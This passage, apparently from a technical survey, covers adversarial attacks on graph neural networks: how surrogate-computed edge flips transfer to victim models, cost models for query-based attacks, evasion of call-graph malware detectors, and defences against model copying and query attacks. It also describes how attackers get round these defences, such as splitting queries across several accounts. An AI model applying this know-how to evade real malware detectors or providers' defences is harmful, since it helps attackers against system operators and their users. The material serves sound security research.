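In 2018, Zügner and colleagues used Nettack's linear surrogate to compute changes to graphs, then trained three victims on the altered graphs: an ordinary GCN; a Column Network (CLN), which also passes information between neighbours; and DeepWalk, which ignores node features and learns its representations without labels. The table shows the share of targets that each victim still classified correctly. Random links connect the target to nodes of other classes, and the indirect attack works only through five of the target's neighbours.

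| Graph and victim | Clean | Nettack | Gradient attack | Random links | Indirect Nettack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora, GCN | 90% | 1% | 3% | 61% | 67% |
| Cora, CLN | 84% | 17% | 18% | 52% | 68% |
| Cora, DeepWalk | 82% | 2% | 10% | 46% | 59% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 88% | 2% | 7% | 60% | 62% |
| Citeseer, CLN | 76% | 20% | 23% | 52% | 54% |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 71% | 1% | 5% | 38% | 48% |
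| PolBlogs, GCN | 93% | 6% | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| PolBlogs, CLN | 92% | 47% | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| PolBlogs, DeepWalk | 63% | 6% | 37% | 30% | 91% |

The direct attack transferred in all nine cases, even to DeepWalk. CLN was the most robust. On PolBlogs, Nettack beat random links by 30 points against the GCN but by only 9 against CLN, so choosing edges with the surrogate lost most of its benefit when the victim was CLN. The indirect attack on PolBlogs coincided with a rise in DeepWalk's accuracy from 63% to 91%.

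This was a lenient test of transfer because Nettack's budget let new links outnumber the target's original ones, which made the exact choice of links matter less. All the figures also come from poisoning. Zügner and colleagues tried evasion only against a GCN on Cora, where direct attacks misled nearly every target with or without retraining. Their results therefore don't show whether the changes would mislead a CLN or DeepWalk model that had already been trained.

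### When a transferred attack beats a direct one

A stricter test compares a transferred attack with a direct attack on the same victim. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* with CAMA, an attack based on class activation mapping. Class activation mapping multiplies each node's final representation by the classifier's weights to estimate how much the node contributes to each class. CAMA then concentrates its changes on the nodes with the largest estimated contributions.

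The strongest version for edges, CAMA-subgraph, keeps the top half of the nodes and uses gradients to choose flips among them, up to 10% of the graph's edges. To test transfer, Wang and colleagues computed the flips on a GCN and applied them to GIN, g-U-Nets (which Mu and colleagues attacked under the name GUNet) and IGNN, which is designed to capture long-range dependencies. The table shows how much accuracy each victim lost, in percentage points.

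| Dataset | GIN, direct | GIN, transferred | IGNN, direct | IGNN, transferred | g-U-Nets, direct | g-U-Nets, transferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MUTAG | 74.4 | 59.5 | 18.6 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| PROTEINS | 33.4 | 24.9 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| NCI1 | 54.4 | 25.8 | 49.7 | 15.8 | 23.8 | 7.5 |
| COX2 | 58.4 | 53.7 | 34.9 | 12.2 | 33.8 | 11.6 |

Attacking the victim directly always did more damage than transferring an attack from a surrogate. Transferred attacks kept between about half and nine tenths of the direct attack's damage against GIN, but usually only about a third against the other two victims. GradArgmax, the simple gradient attack from Dai and colleagues, did less damage than random flipping in 4 of 12 transfer tests.

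When CAMA changed features instead of edges, the transferred attack did more damage than the direct one in only one of 12 comparisons. On COX2, a collection of molecules, features chosen on the GCN lowered GIN's accuracy by 12.9 points, against 9.7 for features chosen on GIN itself. This advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues calculated node importance from gradients (12.4 points transferred, 15.5 direct). GradArgmax also did better after transfer in two tests on MUTAG, but MUTAG has only 188 graphs, so the differences amount to about four graphs in one test and one graph in the other. The simplest edge version of CAMA provides little evidence either way, because its direct and transferred results match to two decimal places in 11 of 12 cases, which suggests that the two tables reuse the same runs.

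A transferred attack can never beat the best possible direct attack, because a direct attacker could choose the same changes. If it beats the direct attack that was actually run, that attack's search must have missed a better set of changes. Wang and colleagues attribute the transferred attack's success to the GCN's ranking of the nodes, but an inaccurate surrogate can also do better by luck. In the earlier example of a wrongly ranked pair of flips, the victim's own gradient ranks a link to a node that scores $-3$ above a deletion. The link produces only a tie, while the deletion would cause an error. A surrogate that wrongly gives that node a score of $-1$ ranks the deletion first, because its error in the score cancels out the gradient's error in ranking the flips.

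### Why a similar surrogate can still mislead

Errors in the surrogate's gradients usually hurt the attacker, and they occur even when the surrogate and victim share an architecture. Gradients poorly estimate the effect of flipping a whole edge, and they change when the model is retrained. In a 2022 study, Liu and colleagues documented both problems and found that node features also make gradients noisy. On Citeseer, adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 to the features around an edge made its gradient fluctuate.

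Their attack, AtkSE, addresses all three problems. It samples gradients at five edge weights for 64 shortlisted flips, and averages over five noisy copies of the features. To reduce the noise from retraining, it carries over part of the previous round's gradient:

$$G_t=g_t+0.8\,G_{t-1},$$

where $g_t$ is the new gradient and $G_t$ the one the attacker uses. If each retraining produced independent errors and the graph barely changed between rounds, this would reduce the noise as much as averaging nine separate trainings, without the extra training.

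With 5% of the edges changed, AtkSE lowered a GCN's accuracy by 0.9 to 4.3 points more than Metattack did across four graphs. Against GraphSAGE, AtkSE was 0.1 to 1.6 points stronger than Metattack on the three citation networks but 1.5 points weaker on PolBlogs. Carrying over past gradients helped AtkSE most, since removing that step weakened the attack by 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.8 for the edge-weight sampling and 0.5 for the noisy copies.

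Better gradients don't help if the surrogate has lost information about the graph. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks*, argue that training on class labels causes this loss. Training pulls nodes of the same class together in the surrogate's final layer, or embedding, so distances there may no longer reflect distances in the graph. A neural-networks paper might be close to theory papers in the citation graph but close to genetics papers in the embedding. The gradient would then favor changes that get the paper misclassified as genetics, although it would be easier to get other models to misclassify it as theory.

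Their remedy, SRLIM, adds a penalty to the surrogate's training loss:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\left[s_{ij}\ln\frac{s_{ij}}{\hat s_{ij}}+(1-s_{ij})\ln\frac{1-s_{ij}}{1-\hat s_{ij}}\right].$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The similarity $s_{ij}$ depends on the shortest path between nodes $i$ and $j$ in the graph and the features of the nodes along it, while $\hat s_{ij}$ is the similarity of $i$ and $j$ in the embedding. The penalty is zero when the two similarities match, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Comparing all pairs would take time proportional to $N^2$, so the attacker compares nodes in small batches and reshuffles them after each pass.

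SRLIM changes only the surrogate, so Liu and colleagues combined it with EpoAtk, a refinement of Metattack that tests several candidate flips. They trained two victims on each altered graph: a GCN, like the surrogate, and ChebNet, the more complex model from which GCN was derived. The table gives the percentage-point rise in misclassification rate with 5% of edges changed.

| Attack | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, ChebNet | Cora, GCN | Cora, ChebNet | Cora-ML, GCN | Cora-ML, ChebNet |
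| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metattack (Meta-Self) | 6.3 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| EpoAtk | 7.2 | 1.8 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| EpoAtk with SRLIM | 7.9 | 2.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 1.4 |

SRLIM added 0.7 to 1.2 points against the GCN and 0.1 to 1.1 against ChebNet. The same attack lost 5.5 to 10.3 points when the victim changed from GCN to ChebNet, so SRLIM recovered only a small part of the loss from the mismatch. On Cora-ML, Metattack was the weakest attack against the GCN but the strongest against ChebNet. An attack that does better against its surrogate's architecture may therefore do worse against a different one.

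Not every unfamiliar architecture resists attacks as well as ChebNet does. AtkSE's flips lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 24.9 points on GraphSAGE, close to the drop of 8.0 to 23.9 points on a GCN.

### TANDIS: attacking an unknown model and task

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture could use an attack that doesn't imitate it. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sharma, Verma and colleagues, 2021) introduced TANDIS, an evasion attack that uses no labels or queries. The attacker doesn't need to know whether the victim classifies nodes or predicts links. TANDIS is designed to change the target's neighbourhood as much as possible, because nearly any GNN's output for a node depends on the nodes around it.

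If $N$ and $N'$ are the sets of nodes near the target before and after the attack, the distortion is

$$1-\frac{|N\cap N'|}{|N\cup N'|}.$$

A new link that adds ten nodes to a neighbourhood of ten produces a distortion of 0.5. Finding the flips that maximise this measure is NP-hard, so Sharma and colleagues approximate it. They train a GIN to place nearby nodes close together, then measure how much farther the altered target is from its old neighbours than from its new ones. Q-learning, the method behind RL-S2V, chooses edges using this distortion as the reward.

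They compared TANDIS with RL-S2V trained on a surrogate GCN, and with GF-Attack, which they computed for a GCN and transferred. The victims included P-GNN, which represents nodes by their position in the graph, and GNNGuard, a defended model. With five flips per target, the victims lost the following shares of their original accuracy:

| Victim | Cora, RL-S2V | Cora, GF-Attack | Cora, TANDIS | CiteSeer, RL-S2V | CiteSeer, GF-Attack | CiteSeer, TANDIS |
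| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCN | 7.6% | 22.6% | 42.5% | 10.2% | 35.5% | 44.9% |
| GraphSAGE | 7.9% | 16.8% | 14.5% | 13.8% | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| GAT | 8.8% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 11.1% | 34.7% | 26.4% |
| GNNGuard | 15.3% | 20.6% | 26.7% | 28.6% | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| P-GNN | 16.6% | 15.1% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% |

Across budgets of 1 to 20 flips on these two graphs, TANDIS beat GF-Attack in 27 of 40 comparisons and tied in two. Sharma and colleagues report that TANDIS did over 50% more damage on average, but that average includes link prediction and predicting whether two nodes share a class, and its lead was clearer on those two tasks.

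In their PubMed results, GF-Attack transferred poorly to some victims. A single flip per target reduced a GCN's accuracy by 36.9% and GAT's by 36.5%, but GraphSAGE's by only 3.8% and P-GNN's by 3.4%. The reductions from TANDIS ranged from 41.6% for the GCN to 3.5% for P-GNN. Replacing TANDIS's internal GIN with a GCN made it stronger against victims that average over neighbours and weaker against P-GNN. TANDIS can attack a model without knowing its architecture, but its effectiveness still depends on that architecture.

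TANDIS chose flips far faster than its rivals. On PubMed it took less than a thousandth of GF-Attack's time, and when allowed more than one flip, RL-S2V had not finished after ten hours. These times exclude training, which took up to three hours per graph on an Nvidia V100. A greedy search for the same kind of distortion did about 20% more damage than TANDIS but took more than 10,000 times as long.

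### Newer tests across architectures

Later studies disagree about which victims resist transfer. In *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), GAT and APPNP, which spreads predictions through the graph by a form of PageRank, were the hardest to mislead with flips computed on other models, while GCN was easy. Flips computed on attention-based models such as GAT transferred best. In *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), however, an attack optimised on a GCN hurt GAT more than it hurt a GCN or its linear version, and GAT's accuracy on Cora fell almost to chance. But that attack takes effect when the operator makes the model forget some of its training data, so GAT's drop in accuracy may partly reflect how forgetting affects it.

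Graph transformers differ more from a GCN, because each node can draw on every other node in the graph. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) compares direct attacks on them with PR-BCD flips computed on a GCN. One victim, Graphormer, adjusts the attention between two nodes according to how many edges apart they are. A new edge can shorten many of these distances, but a two-layer GCN surrogate captures only effects within two edges. The distances are whole numbers and have no useful gradient, so Foth and colleagues interpolated between them to attack Graphormer directly.

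On Reddit Threads, a collection of discussion networks, direct attacks were clearly stronger than transferred ones for three of four transformers. The exception was SAN, which describes each node's position using eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. Flips chosen to fool the GCN misled SAN more often than the direct attack did. Foth and colleagues suggest that their approximation of the eigenvectors made the gradients noisy or the search harder. On CLUSTER, a collection of synthetic graphs, the flips chosen for the GCN transferred well. Only one node per cluster has a label in these graphs, so attacks on any model tend to target the links of those nodes.

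When Foth and colleagues attacked transformers by adding nodes to retweet networks, perturbations computed on other transformers worked better than those computed on a GCN. This supports choosing a surrogate similar to the victim, though they compared the strongest of several transformer attacks with only one GCN attack.

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) offers an explanation for some of this variation, in attacks on features. It writes the best perturbation for a GCN as a product of two factors:

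$$\Delta X^*\propto\big(\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\big)\,w_1^\top.$$

The first factor, in which $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, determines how much to change each node. It depends only on the nodes' degrees, so it is the same for every victim. The second, $w_1$, determines which features to change and comes from the surrogate's weights. On Cora-ML, where different architectures learned a similar $w_1$, other victims lost 97.5% to 101.6% as much accuracy as the GCN. On graphs whose features only record presence or absence, the same architectures learned different $w_1$, and the other victims lost only 21% to 69% as much accuracy as the GCN. Gradient attacks that recalculated their direction at each step were less affected.

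### Architecture, training data or a defence

Most of these experiments change only the victim's architecture. The comparison between GCN and ChebNet is the cleanest, because both victims were trained on the same altered graphs. Zhao and colleagues found that a surrogate trained on the victim's outputs can also work poorly if its architecture doesn't match the victim's. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can compute flips on surrogates with different architectures and keep the flips that damage all of them.

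Different training data can weaken transfer even when the surrogate and victim share an architecture, so testing an attack on more architectures would not reveal this problem. Metattack, for example, did far less damage when Zhan and Pei trained the victim GCN on different nodes from those used to compute the attack.

A defence can stop an attack from transferring even when the surrogate has the same architecture as the victim, as happened with the node-injection attack AGIA in the tests of QUGIA. To tell whether attacks fail because the defence is strong or because the surrogate lacks it, Ngo and colleagues transferred PR-BCD attacks from a fixed GCN and also ran PR-BCD directly against each defended model.

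### Showing that a surrogate is inadequate

A transferred attack may have a low success rate because the surrogate is poor or because the victim resists any attack. On PROTEINS, CAMA-subgraph's transferred flips lowered g-U-Nets' accuracy by only 1.0 point, but the direct attack lowered it by only 3.7. The best evidence that the surrogate is at fault is a direct attack that does much more damage to the same victim with the same budget and permitted changes. If the direct attack does no better, the surrogate may be adequate or the direct attack may be weak, as SAN's results show.

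Random flips provide a second benchmark. If flips chosen using the surrogate do no more damage than random flips of the same kind, the surrogate's gradients contribute nothing against that victim. The comparison requires enough targets, because success rates of 60% and 40% differ by almost three standard errors with 100 targets per attack, but by only 1.3 with 20.

An attacker who can query the victim for scores can test the surrogate before relying on it. They can submit some flips the surrogate ranks highly and some random ones, then compare how much each lowers the victim's margin. Checking whether the two models predict the same classes doesn't replace this test. For poisoning, the comparison requires retraining the victim, because querying a model trained on the clean graph doesn't show how training on an altered graph would change its predictions.

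## When queries cost less than a surrogate

If a surrogate's flips transfer well enough, the choice between a surrogate and queries depends on which takes fewer resources. An attacker can train a surrogate once and use it against many targets, whereas most query attacks start again with each target. An attacker who copies the victim needs queries only to make the copy and then works offline.

### The break-even point

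For $M$ targets, the three routes cost

$$C_{\text{surrogate}}=S+Ms,\qquad C_{\text{query}}=M(qc+a),\qquad C_{\text{copy}}=Kc+R+Ms.$$

Here $S$ is the cost of gathering data and training a surrogate, and $s$ is the cost of computing one target's flips on it. A query attack makes $q$ queries per target at a cost of $c$ each, and $a$ is the cost of the attacker's own computation. Copying the model takes $K$ queries in total, and training the copy costs $R$.

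The units can be time or money. In time, $c$ is the victim's response time or the wait that a rate limit imposes, whichever is longer. In money, $c$ is the fee. The two totals can be added only if the attacker assigns a monetary value to time.

Setting the first two costs equal gives the break-even number of targets:

$$M^*=\frac{S}{qc+a-s}.$$

Queries are cheaper than the surrogate until the number of targets reaches this value. If $qc+a$ is no larger than $s$, the surrogate never becomes cheaper. For a copy, $Kc+R$ replaces $S$. As $c$ grows, the break-even number for a copy approaches $K/q$, which doesn't depend on $c$. A high fee or a strict rate limit therefore makes both copying and direct query attacks expensive, but hardly affects which is cheaper.

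These formulas count the targets attacked, not the targets misled. If the surrogate's flips succeed on a share $\rho_S$ of targets and the query attack on a share $\rho_Q$, equal cost per error requires

$$M^*=\frac{S}{\frac{\rho_S}{\rho_Q}(qc+a)-s}.$$

A surrogate that succeeds half as often needs at least twice as many targets to pay off.

### The sign attack under rate limits and fees

The sign-gradient attack by Mu and colleagues took about 1,800 queries and 110 seconds per IMDB graph, or 61 milliseconds per query. Much of that time was probably the attacker's own computation. The cluster search that begins the attack made 293 queries in 6.5 seconds, so the victim probably answered each one within about 22 milliseconds. RL-S2V took 4.2 seconds per query on the same dataset, so an attack's time per query is a poor measure of how fast the victim responds.

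With a limit of one query per second, the same attack takes 30 minutes per graph, and the attacker can do the computation while waiting between queries. The table shows different limits. These limits are assumptions, as are the one hour needed to prepare the surrogate and the 10 seconds it takes per graph.

| Assumed rate limit | Time per graph | Time for 100 graphs | Break-even with the surrogate |
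| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 110 seconds | 3 hours | 36 graphs |
| 10 queries per second | 3 minutes | 5 hours | 21 graphs |
| 1 query per second | 30 minutes | 50 hours | 2 graphs |
| 1 query per minute | 30 hours | 125 days | Surrogate cheaper from the first graph |

The break-even number depends heavily on how hard the training data is to get. If the attacker also has to spend 40 hours labelling graphs, it rises from 36 graphs to about 1,480 without a rate limit, and from 2 to 82 at one query per second. If no labelling is needed but the surrogate succeeds half as often as the queries, it rises to 80 without a rate limit and 4 at one query per second.

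Query fees can matter more than running time. Mu and colleagues note that machine-learning services often charge per query. If each query costs a tenth of a cent, the attack costs $1.80 per graph, and a surrogate that costs $20 to prepare and almost nothing to run would pay off after 11 graphs. At one cent per query, the surrogate would pay off after the first graph, and at a hundredth of a cent, only after 111.

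Rate limits are easier to get around than fees. The 100 test directions in each step of the sign attack do not depend on one another, so an attacker with ten accounts could send them in parallel. If the limit applies per account, this cuts the time from 30 minutes to a little over three, but the fee stays the same.

### When copying pays off

For node classification, DFDA's soft-label search on Cora can be compared with the copying experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The next table uses the ratio $K/q$, which assumes that queries account for nearly all the cost. The copied models come from CEGA and agreed with the victim on more than 90% of nodes.

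| DFDA's queries per target | DFDA's success rate | Break-even, 680-query copy | Break-even, 2,700-query copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 68% | 23 targets | 90 targets |
| 75 | 82% | 9 targets | 36 targets |
| 300 | 94% | 2.3 targets | 9 targets |

An attacker with one or two targets should query the victim directly, while one with a hundred should copy it, provided that flips computed on the copy also work on the victim. Zhao and colleagues measured how well the copy agreed with the victim, not whether attacks succeeded. If those flips succeeded half as often as DFDA's, every break-even number would double. The attacker can count only the targets reached before the operator retrains the victim.

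### Why timings from different tasks don't combine

CEGA took 1.1 minutes to copy a victim model on Cora, and the sign attack took 110 seconds per IMDB graph. The ratio of these times, 0.6, is meaningless as evidence that copying saves time from the first target, because an IMDB query classifies one graph of about 20 nodes, while a Cora query classifies a node in a graph of 2,708. A copy of the Cora model also can't classify IMDB graphs, so training one doesn't replace any of the sign attack's queries.

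Even within node classification, attacks are measured in different units. Metattack computes one poisoned graph meant to harm every node, so there is no natural way to measure its computation per target. Papers also use different hardware. A fair comparison would run the surrogate and query-based attacks on the same machine, against the same victim and targets, with the same permitted flips. Query counts are easier to compare across machines than seconds are, but they still depend on the task.

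### Whether an outsider can query an altered graph

These sums hold only if the attacker can submit an altered graph and get an answer. Malware detection comes close to this, because the attacker controls the whole file. Some detectors represent a program as a graph of which functions call which others, so changing the program changes the graph. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack that alters Windows malware in this way, guided by the detector's maliciousness score. The attack replaces a function call with a jump to new code, which makes the original call, then calls functions that do nothing, and returns.

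The attack's best version evaded three detectors 85% to 100% of the time. Against two of them, one to three dummy functions per altered call were enough. The third averages over all the functions in a program, so the attack added 2,500 to 3,500 dummy functions per altered call. The attacker must rebuild the program for each query, which raises $c$, and the rebuilt program must still work. In sandbox tests, 86% to 97% of the evasive files kept their malicious behaviour, and the rest were useless to an attacker.

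Malware authors can also avoid querying the detector they want to fool. In *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023), the BagAmmo attack queried one detector, and the researchers then uploaded the altered apps to VirusTotal, which ran about 60 others. The attack made no further queries, yet a smaller share of these detectors flagged the altered apps than the originals. An attacker who runs the first detector privately can't be charged a fee or have an account closed, but the attack then succeeds only if the altered apps also fool the target detector.

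Other services never accept a graph from the customer. *ATOM* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where the operator holds a fixed graph. A customer names a node and receives its predicted class, its direct links and its neighbours' features. That is enough to copy the model, but to test a flip, an attacker would have to make the change in the real network and wait for the operator to update the graph.

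Ma and colleagues describe queries as lightweight, which is apt when the model scores hypothetical graphs. On a live network, an attacker using GraphTextack would have to create about 1,500 trial accounts or papers for each node finally added. Waiting for answers would also slow an attack. Assuming each answer took a day, DFDA's 300 queries would take 300 days, because a target can have only one set of links at a time.

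Fraud detection has the same difficulty. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) simulates gangs behind spam reviews, fake news and false medical insurance claims. Its attack, MonTi, generates the attributes and links of all the fake nodes at once, which suits a network where trial edits are slow and visible.

Network intrusion detectors give outsiders even less access, since their operators do not design them to answer outside queries. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade such a detector. The most practical attacks on these detectors are blind changes that need neither a model nor queries.

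### When some queries cost more than others

Assigning the same cost to every query is also too simple for a security system. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) points out that only inputs classified as malicious trigger further checks. The term $qc$ then splits into two parts, one for queries classified as harmless and one for those classified as malicious.

The sign attack would be expensive under such pricing. About 1,400 to 1,500 of its queries fall near the decision boundary. If the detector flagged half of these as malicious, each graph would produce at least 700 flags. Suppose the operator closes an account after 50 flags and a new account costs $1. The attacker would then pay $14 per graph for accounts alone, nearly eight times the $1.80 in fees calculated above. The flag rate, the account limit and the account price are all assumptions, but they show how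 flags could come to dominate the cost.

Researchers have redesigned image attacks to trigger fewer flags. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reports that these stealthier versions reduced the number to a few hundred, but argues that this is still enough to alert a defender, who can respond with rate limits, block lists or human review. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes a method that adjusts both the gradient estimate and the search because some queries are worse for the attacker than others, and reports further gains. The method assumes that the decision boundary is roughly flat nearby, which is doubtful for graphs, where the smallest possible change is adding or removing a whole edge.

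### Detecting many similar queries

Stateful detection, which looks for series of similar queries, is another way to make query-based attacks harder. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed it for evasion attacks in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, and introduced query blinding, a way around it. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), such a defence stores a compact representation of every query. If a new query is too close to a stored one, the operator rejects it or bans the account.

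The 2019 detector cleared its memory after each detection to save computation. According to *Blacklight* (2020), it caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries as a result, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could keep attacking. Blacklight covers all accounts at once and cut the success of some image attacks to zero. But comparing queries one by one can flag honest users, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that attackers can adjust their steps to stay just outside the similarity threshold.

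*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* describes a detector that first looks for similar queries, then checks whether their scores are correlated over time. The second check helps distinguish attacks from harmless inputs that resemble one another, such as security camera frames, because only an attacker's queries depend on the classifier's previous answer. The detector caught up to 100% of attack sequences with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier detector. If one sequence in a thousand were an attack, a 6% false positive rate would still produce about 60 false alarms for each real attack.

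These detectors were built for evasion attacks on image classifiers and could be less reliable on graph services. A chemist who uses a model to improve a compound submits many similar molecules, choosing each one based on the last prediction, so the chemist's query history would look much like that of a sign attack.

### Detecting and disrupting copying

The detectors designed for GNN services are built to catch model copying instead. ATOM tracks each customer's sequence of queries, including how each query differs from the last and how well connected the queried nodes are. On Cora it caught 93.7% of simulated attackers. Its F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 86.9%, so roughly one alarm in five was for an honest user. PRADA, an older detector based on the assumption that honest queries follow a normal distribution, had an F1 score of 11.2%.

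ATOM needs time to detect an attacker. After the first quarter of the queries, it did about as well as rival methods, and it outperformed them only later. But a copied model improves most with its early queries. Cheng and colleagues tested ATOM on simulated queries and left attackers who use several accounts for future work.

Such defences can also make the service less accurate for honest customers. On Cora, Zhao and colleagues measured 79.6% accuracy for a service that returned only the predicted class. Accuracy was 40.2% with PRADA and 41.0% with a defence that gives misleading answers to suspicious queries. With a third defence, gradient redirection, it was 79.8%.

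*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) presents an active defence that makes a model's answers less reliable as a customer explores more of the graph. It relies on the observation that copying the model well requires varied queries.

1. Before deployment, the operator divides the training graph into communities with the Louvain algorithm and records the average embedding of each.
2. For each query, the defence finds the community whose average embedding is closest to that of the queried node.
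3. It updates $\tau$, the share of all communities that the account's queries have covered.
4. It swaps the score of the predicted class with that of a random class, with probability

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1+e^{10(1-2\tau)}}.$$

The probability of a swap is 0.03% when an account has covered 10% of the communities, 1.8% at 30%, 50% at half and 98% at 70%.

Xu and colleagues tested ADAGE on ACM, a network of papers in three classes, against attackers who queried 226 nodes. Honest users queried only nodes in one community, and the table gives the range over three such communities.

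| Victim and copy | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Copy's accuracy, ADAGE | Victim's accuracy, no defence | Honest users' accuracy, ADAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAT | 88.5% | 36.9% | 90.0% | 87.3–88.7% |
| GIN | 85.5% | 30.5% | 88.3% | 84.2–88.1% |
| GraphSAGE | 88.1% | 31.1% | 90.8% | 88.6–90.2% |
| Graph transformer | 88.3% | 32.3% | 96.7% | 94.4–95.6% |

The copies became nearly useless, while honest users lost at most about four points. In a test where the service returned embeddings, the defence increased the running time by 1% to 3.4%.

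Xu and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who knew about it. Repeating each query up to 200 times to average out the noise barely helped. With 2,000 repetitions, which would mean 452,000 queries, a copy built from embeddings was still about 14 points less accurate than one from an undefended victim. An attacker who knew the communities and stayed within a few of them reached 55.2%, against 87.3% without the defence.

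An attacker with several accounts is a more serious problem. When the service returns embeddings, ADAGE can transform them differently for each account, so that combining the answers from two accounts took about 162 times as much computation as training a model from scratch. That protection doesn't apply to class scores, for which Xu and colleagues suggest raising the cost of revealing queries. Without such a measure, an attacker could copy the model for the price of ten accounts by splitting the 226 queries among them. Each account would cover at most 23 of the 300 communities, and the formula gives a swap probability of 0.02%, so almost every answer would be correct.

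The results for honest users also depend on those users querying only a small part of the graph. Xu and colleagues think customers with very diverse queries are rare. A bank that wanted a score for every account in its network would be such a customer, and by the end almost all the answers it received would be altered.

Xu and colleagues tested ADAGE only against copying, and its formula suggests that it would do little against evasion. An attacker who tries 1,800 variants of one node's links keeps querying the same part of the graph. Even if the flips moved the node's embedding through 30 of the 300 communities, ADAGE would alter, on average, fewer than one of the 1,800 answers. An attacker with a hundred targets, each in a different community, would face a swap probability of only 3.4%.
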